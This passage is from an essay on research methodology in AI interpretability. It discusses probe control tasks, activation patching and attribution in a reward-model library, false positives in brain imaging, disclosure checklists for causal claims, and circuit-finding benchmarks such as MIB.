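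This protects only people who run the whole procedure. Someone can skip the random directions, compute a single score, and still get a plausible number. Even the full procedure guards against only one error. The direction comes from a classifier's weights, so it can still include neurons that only cancel noise, as Haufe and colleagues showed for brain recordings.

Researchers were still using both that result and control tasks in November 2026. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gave two language models the same questions under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for the answer alone. They copied activations from the reasoning run, one token at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed"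 if it did not. Linear probes could distinguish the two kinds on new questions. Across 25 tasks, the average chance that a probe ranked a random recovering activation above a random failed one was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The paper includes control tasks for these probes. It also cites Hewitt and Liang for the idea that linear probes are too simple to learn a task themselves. That is not quite what Hewitt and Liang found, because their linear probe reached 71.2% accuracy on random labels.

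Mehrafarin and Konstas then needed a direction that separates recovering from failed activations. Citing Haufe and colleagues, they used the average activation of each class instead of the probe's weights. The reason this helps is that, for a yes-or-no label y with a share p of yes cases,

Cov(x, y) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. The difference between the averages therefore points the same way as the covariance pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend. A neuron that only measures noise has the same average in both classes and drops out. So a warning published for brain imaging in 2013 changed how researchers analysed a language model thirteen years later.

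Their main result needs a different control, because control tasks test only whether a probe can memorise labels. For each question, they rotated the last activation of the direct prompt towards a direction built from that question's own recovering and failed activations. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for step-by-step reasoning. But an activation counts as recovering only if it leads to the correct answer, so building the direction requires knowing that answer, and the direction may simply encode it. Averaging the directions over a task brought accuracy back to 46%, as one would expect if each encoded its own answer. However, the model often wrote a few intermediate steps first, which suggests that it was partly solving the question itself. One could test this by building directions from activations that lead to a particular wrong answer. If the model then gave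 that wrong answer just as reliably, the directions would not be evidence of a way to solve the question.

### Checks in software

Many people choose a method because its software is convenient, so it makes sense to put warnings in the software. The *reward-lens* library does this in two ways.

The library keeps attribution and patching results apart. Attribution measures how much a component's output adds directly to the reward model's score, while patching measures how the score changes when the component's activations come from another text. The library returns the two as different types of object with the same layout, so users can't easily confuse them but can plot them side by side. In the library's own tests on two reward models, the two methods ranked components differently, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one example, the last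 feedforward block had the largest attribution (5.60 points of reward) but almost no effect when patched, while patching the first block changed the reward by 30.31.

*reward-lens* presents the disagreement as a property of the models, in which later components compensate for a patched one. That can't explain the result for the last block, because only a normalisation step follows it, so patching it should change the reward by roughly its attribution. One possible cause is that the library copies activations position by position only as far as the shorter text reaches. If the source text is shorter, the patch never reaches the final token, from which the score is read. The first block's effect, by contrast, is suspiciously large. It is several times the average difference in reward between a preferred and a rejected answer (6.4), and copying that block's output between different texts pairs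 one word's vector with information about another word. The comparison also used only one pair of texts for each correlation. Making two results easy to compare is a good idea, but both results also need to be correct.

The library's other safeguard is its automatic check on patched activations. The distance D that it uses, called the Mahalanobis distance, takes correlations into account. Suppose that two units have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The values (1, 1) give D ≈ 1, whereas (1, −1) gives

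D = √(2 / (1 − 0.99)) ≈ 14

although each value is ordinary by itself. So the distance can detect an abnormal combination, at least within one component.

The default threshold of 2 flags almost every long vector, patched or not, so the library labels nearly every component with a large effect "pernicious". Its reliability score is one minus the share of components with that label, and it warns users when the score is below 0.7. With 64 components, the warning appears once 20 of them have large effects, even if their activations are normal.

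A better threshold would still miss a lot. The models in these tests have 4,096 activations per component. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a cutoff of D ≈ 65.6 would flag 1% of them. But pushing an activation ten standard deviations along a single direction raises D² by only 100 on average, from 4,096 to 4,196, so D is about 64.8 and the activation usually passes. More fundamentally, an activation copied from another real text is normal for its component by definition. Its combination with the other components may be abnormal, but the library compares each component only with its own past values. The check is better suited to zero ablation.

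Anyone could find the faulty threshold by running the check on unpatched activations. If the check flags those too, it is not measuring the damage from patching.

### What happened in brain imaging

A test of this kind exposed a fault in the standard software for brain imaging. In 2016 Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the participants had been doing a task. Since there was no task, any group difference was a false positive, which should have appeared in about 5% of analyses. With some common settings in the three most popular software packages, the rate reached 70%.

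The dead salmon had become famous seven years earlier as a warning about testing many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. These packages did correct for it. But the procedure that failed looks for clusters of active points, and it assumed that the similarity between neighbouring points falls off with distance in a particular way, which it does not in real scans. Researchers could therefore follow the salmon's lesson and still get false positives. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to find out how large a cluster arises by chance, mostly gave the correct rate of false positives.

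It is harder to tell how much the salmon study changed what researchers did. Eklund and colleagues cited a survey of 241 brain-imaging papers, about 40% of which reported no correction. One survey can't show whether that share had fallen since the salmon study. Correction also doesn't remove every source of disagreement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging dataset to answer the same question and got different results.

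This history is a reason to test defaults on data with no real effect before many people rely on them, because a default and any mistake in it spread faster than a warning in a paper. Such tests are easier for interpretability researchers, who can randomise a network at will, than they were for Eklund and colleagues, who needed hundreds of scans that other scientists had shared.

### Stating the assumptions

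Disclosure rules work differently. They don't tell researchers which test to run, but they make a missing test easier to notice. Lin and Liu propose five requirements for interpretability papers:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
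4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the result changes if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu want to borrow a habit from econometrics, not its statistical methods. Economists state the conditions their causal claims depend on so that others can challenge those conditions. They often study the effects of things that nobody assigned at random, such as job training. Comparing the wages of trained and untrained workers supports a causal claim only if, among workers with the same recorded characteristics, those who chose training would not have earned more anyway. One worker's training must also not change another's wage. Lin and Liu acknowledge that stating such conditions did not end disputes in economics, and they offer no measurement of whether it made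 published results more reliable.

Lin and Liu use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to show how stating a method's assumptions might help. Calling an SAE's features the model's own assumes that there is one correct set of features to find. In 2025 Leask and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing SAEs of different sizes, and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. That alone is weak evidence against the assumption, because a small SAE may have no room for them. The stronger evidence is that they could also break the larger SAE's features down into combinations of others. Lin and Liu argue that earlier papers relied on this assumption without stating it. If those papers had stated it, someone might have tested it sooner.

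Joshi and colleagues make three requests that overlap with this list. They ask authors to name the *estimand* (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the kind of intervention needed to measure it, and the other explanations that fit the evidence equally well. For a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, the estimand is how well refusal can be decoded from a layer. For a claim that the layer controls refusal, the estimand is the change in refusals when a researcher alters that layer's activations.

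*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts more weight on statistics. It recommends a workflow in which authors report how badly even their best explanation fits, how much the result varies between random seeds and datasets, and how it compares with explicit null models. If several explanations fit equally well, authors should report all of them instead of picking one.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, from July 2026, covers methods that score inputs. It has ten items to report, including the baseline, whether a map shows signed or absolute values, and the known failures that could apply. The item on known failures passes on old warnings most directly. In a worked example about loans, this entry gives a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio, so the method may misestimate their joint effect.

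The same checklist shows how a warning can lose detail as it spreads. One item is a randomisation test, and the example entry for integrated gradients records only a pass, without the similarity measure used, although a map can pass by one measure and fail by another. A table in the paper also lists integrated gradients and gradient times input as passing both randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues, whose own results for these two methods were mixed.

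### A disclosure for one claim

The amnesic-probing experiments on BERT can show what a completed disclosure looks like. The entries below combine the requirements of the different proposals.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Causal: in its last layer, BERT uses linearly readable information about coarse parts of speech to predict words |
| Quantity measured | Word accuracy after removing this information (61.9%), compared with removing equally many random directions (89.7%) |
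| Null model for the probe | In a separate test on 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than randomised networks, so the probe's success in the last layer is weak evidence of learning |
| Assumption 1: the removal deletes only parts of speech | Supplying the correct labels and retraining the final step restored accuracy to 97.3%, but retraining may have repaired other damage. If the assumption fails, the gap of 27.8 points overstates the use of parts of speech |
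| Assumption 2: the removal is complete | It deletes only what a linear classifier can find. If a nonlinear probe still succeeds, the gap may understate the use |
| Assumption 3: the altered activations are not too abnormal | With the predicted word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns, which general damage would not explain well. If the assumption fails, part of the gap is damage from abnormal values |
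| Scope | One model and one layer. The result does not show where BERT works out parts of speech |

The claim still stands, but the gap of 27.8 points does not measure how much BERT relies on parts of speech, because two of the assumptions could make the gap too large and another could make it too small. Readers could not have learned this from the bare statement that "probing is correlational". The table also shows that the most useful next experiments are a nonlinear probe after the removal and a comparison with randomised networks on more data.

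### Benchmarks with a known answer

Disclosure depends on somebody noticing a weak assumption. If researchers know a network's mechanism in advance, they can check whether a method finds it. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the mechanism is known from the start. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary model. A compromise is to train a network while forcing it to use a chosen circuit.

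Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included one such network in a benchmark that otherwise uses ordinary language models. One part of the benchmark tests methods that search for circuits. For ordinary models, nobody knows the true circuit, so the score measures how well a proposed circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full network N:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores of two competing answers, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If f is 1, the circuit matches the full model. The researchers compute f for circuits of many sizes and report its average distance from 1, so a smaller distance is better. For the network with a known circuit, they report the chance that a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. The table compares some of the methods on the task of identifying indirect objects.

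| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fast approximation of patching, using gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| More accurate approximation, averaging gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Similarity between vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

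Patching each connection scores best on GPT-2 small but does worse than random scores on the network whose circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. Only one network has a known circuit, and random scores got 0.44 on it instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little. But the table is enough to show that a method can reproduce a model's behaviour without finding its mechanism.

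The replacement value matters here too. On GPT-2 small, the gradient approximation scored 0.03 with values from a paired prompt and 0.28 with means (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the evaluation also uses paired prompts. On the known circuit, where higher is better, paired prompts had no advantage (0.73, against 0.78 with means). Part of the lead of paired prompts on GPT-2 small may come from using the same kind of replacement value as the evaluation.

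The other part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. On one set of science questions, swapping selected neurons in Gemma-2-2B produced the predicted answer 82% of the time on average across layers, compared with 70% for SAE features and 88% for DAS.

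But the benchmark would not detect DAS using the wrong mechanism. The score counts how often a swap produces the predicted output, and DAS trains its directions to maximise that score. In Liu and Chen's experiments, DAS often succeeded through pathways that the researchers had planted. Mueller and colleagues prefer swaps to other replacement values because a swapped component only takes values that it has on some input, but that does not guarantee a normal combination of components. The benchmark therefore relies on an assumption that earlier work had already questioned.

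A low score can also be ambiguous. All methods did poorly at finding a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Either the methods missed the variable or the model adds in some other way.

Benchmarks also lose value when everyone works on the same tasks. To limit this, Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set and include two little-studied tasks alongside two familiar ones.

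### Keeping a warning up to date

A paper or checklist can keep recommending a test after other researchers have found flaws in the test. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a platform for continuous review to address this. Researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections that don't fit into a paper. They would also debate guidelines on pages that anyone could revise. Software would record which evidence each claim depends on and alert people following the claim if someone refuted an assumption behind it.

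Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A third paper showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. A shared record might have revealed this earlier, though the third paper suggests that ordinary publication can also resolve such conflicts.

The proposal is untested, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet gathered the active users it needs. They hope to attract reviewers by giving them public portfolios of their work, and they cite the online forum LessWrong as evidence that people will discuss papers without formal rewards. But discussions on such forums can stay within one group, as much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability did, so a new platform would have to reach people outside the community that runs it.

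### Objections to requiring controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many null models take little compute. Shuffling labels or randomising one block of a network requires no retraining, and 20 randomised networks are enough for a single test to reach a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 ≈ 0.048. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT, and divides the threshold by 12 to correct for multiple tests, needs at least 240 randomised networks.

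Interventions can take much longer than attribution. With *reward-lens*, computing attributions for one pair of texts takes about 10 seconds, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes. For the roughly 695 pairs in its tests, attribution would take about 2 hours and patching almost 350. A paper can reasonably use attribution for a first search and patch only the candidates, provided that it makes the weaker claim about the components it didn't patch.

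Checklists can be filled in by rote. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish real tests from perfunctory entries, and they supply templates for each method. Templates save work, but they also make rote answers easy because authors can copy the text into any paper. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Asking for a number and a comparison instead of a yes or no would help. An entry such as "rank correlation with the map from a random network: 0.45" is harder to fill in without running the test than "passed".

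Requiring papers to state their assumptions could harm exploratory work, because someone looking for new phenomena can't state every assumption in advance. The proposals mostly accept this. Lin and Liu's requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Authors could still claim the exemption in the limitations section while making a causal claim in the title. Lin and Liu's rule that the abstract must state the type of claim would mostly prevent this, with almost no extra work for authors.

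On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps with a practical task, and nobody needs to prove that it describes the true mechanism. Joshi and colleagues accept that this approach has had successes. For example, steering has made models refuse requests, and chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a network. But Joshi and colleagues argue that predicting when a success will carry over to new conditions still requires causal assumptions. Lan and colleagues add that someone has to define what counts as working, and that a benchmark may leave out cases that matter in use.

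The pragmatic view is right that a developer who only wants to flag false answers doesn't need to know whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. But showing that a method is useful also requires a control. SAEs with partly frozen components made targeted edits to a model about as well as fully trained ones, so successful edits are not a reason to train every component. For a detector, the equivalent control is a simple classifier that reads only the text. If it catches as many false answers as the probe, the developer doesn't need to look inside the model.
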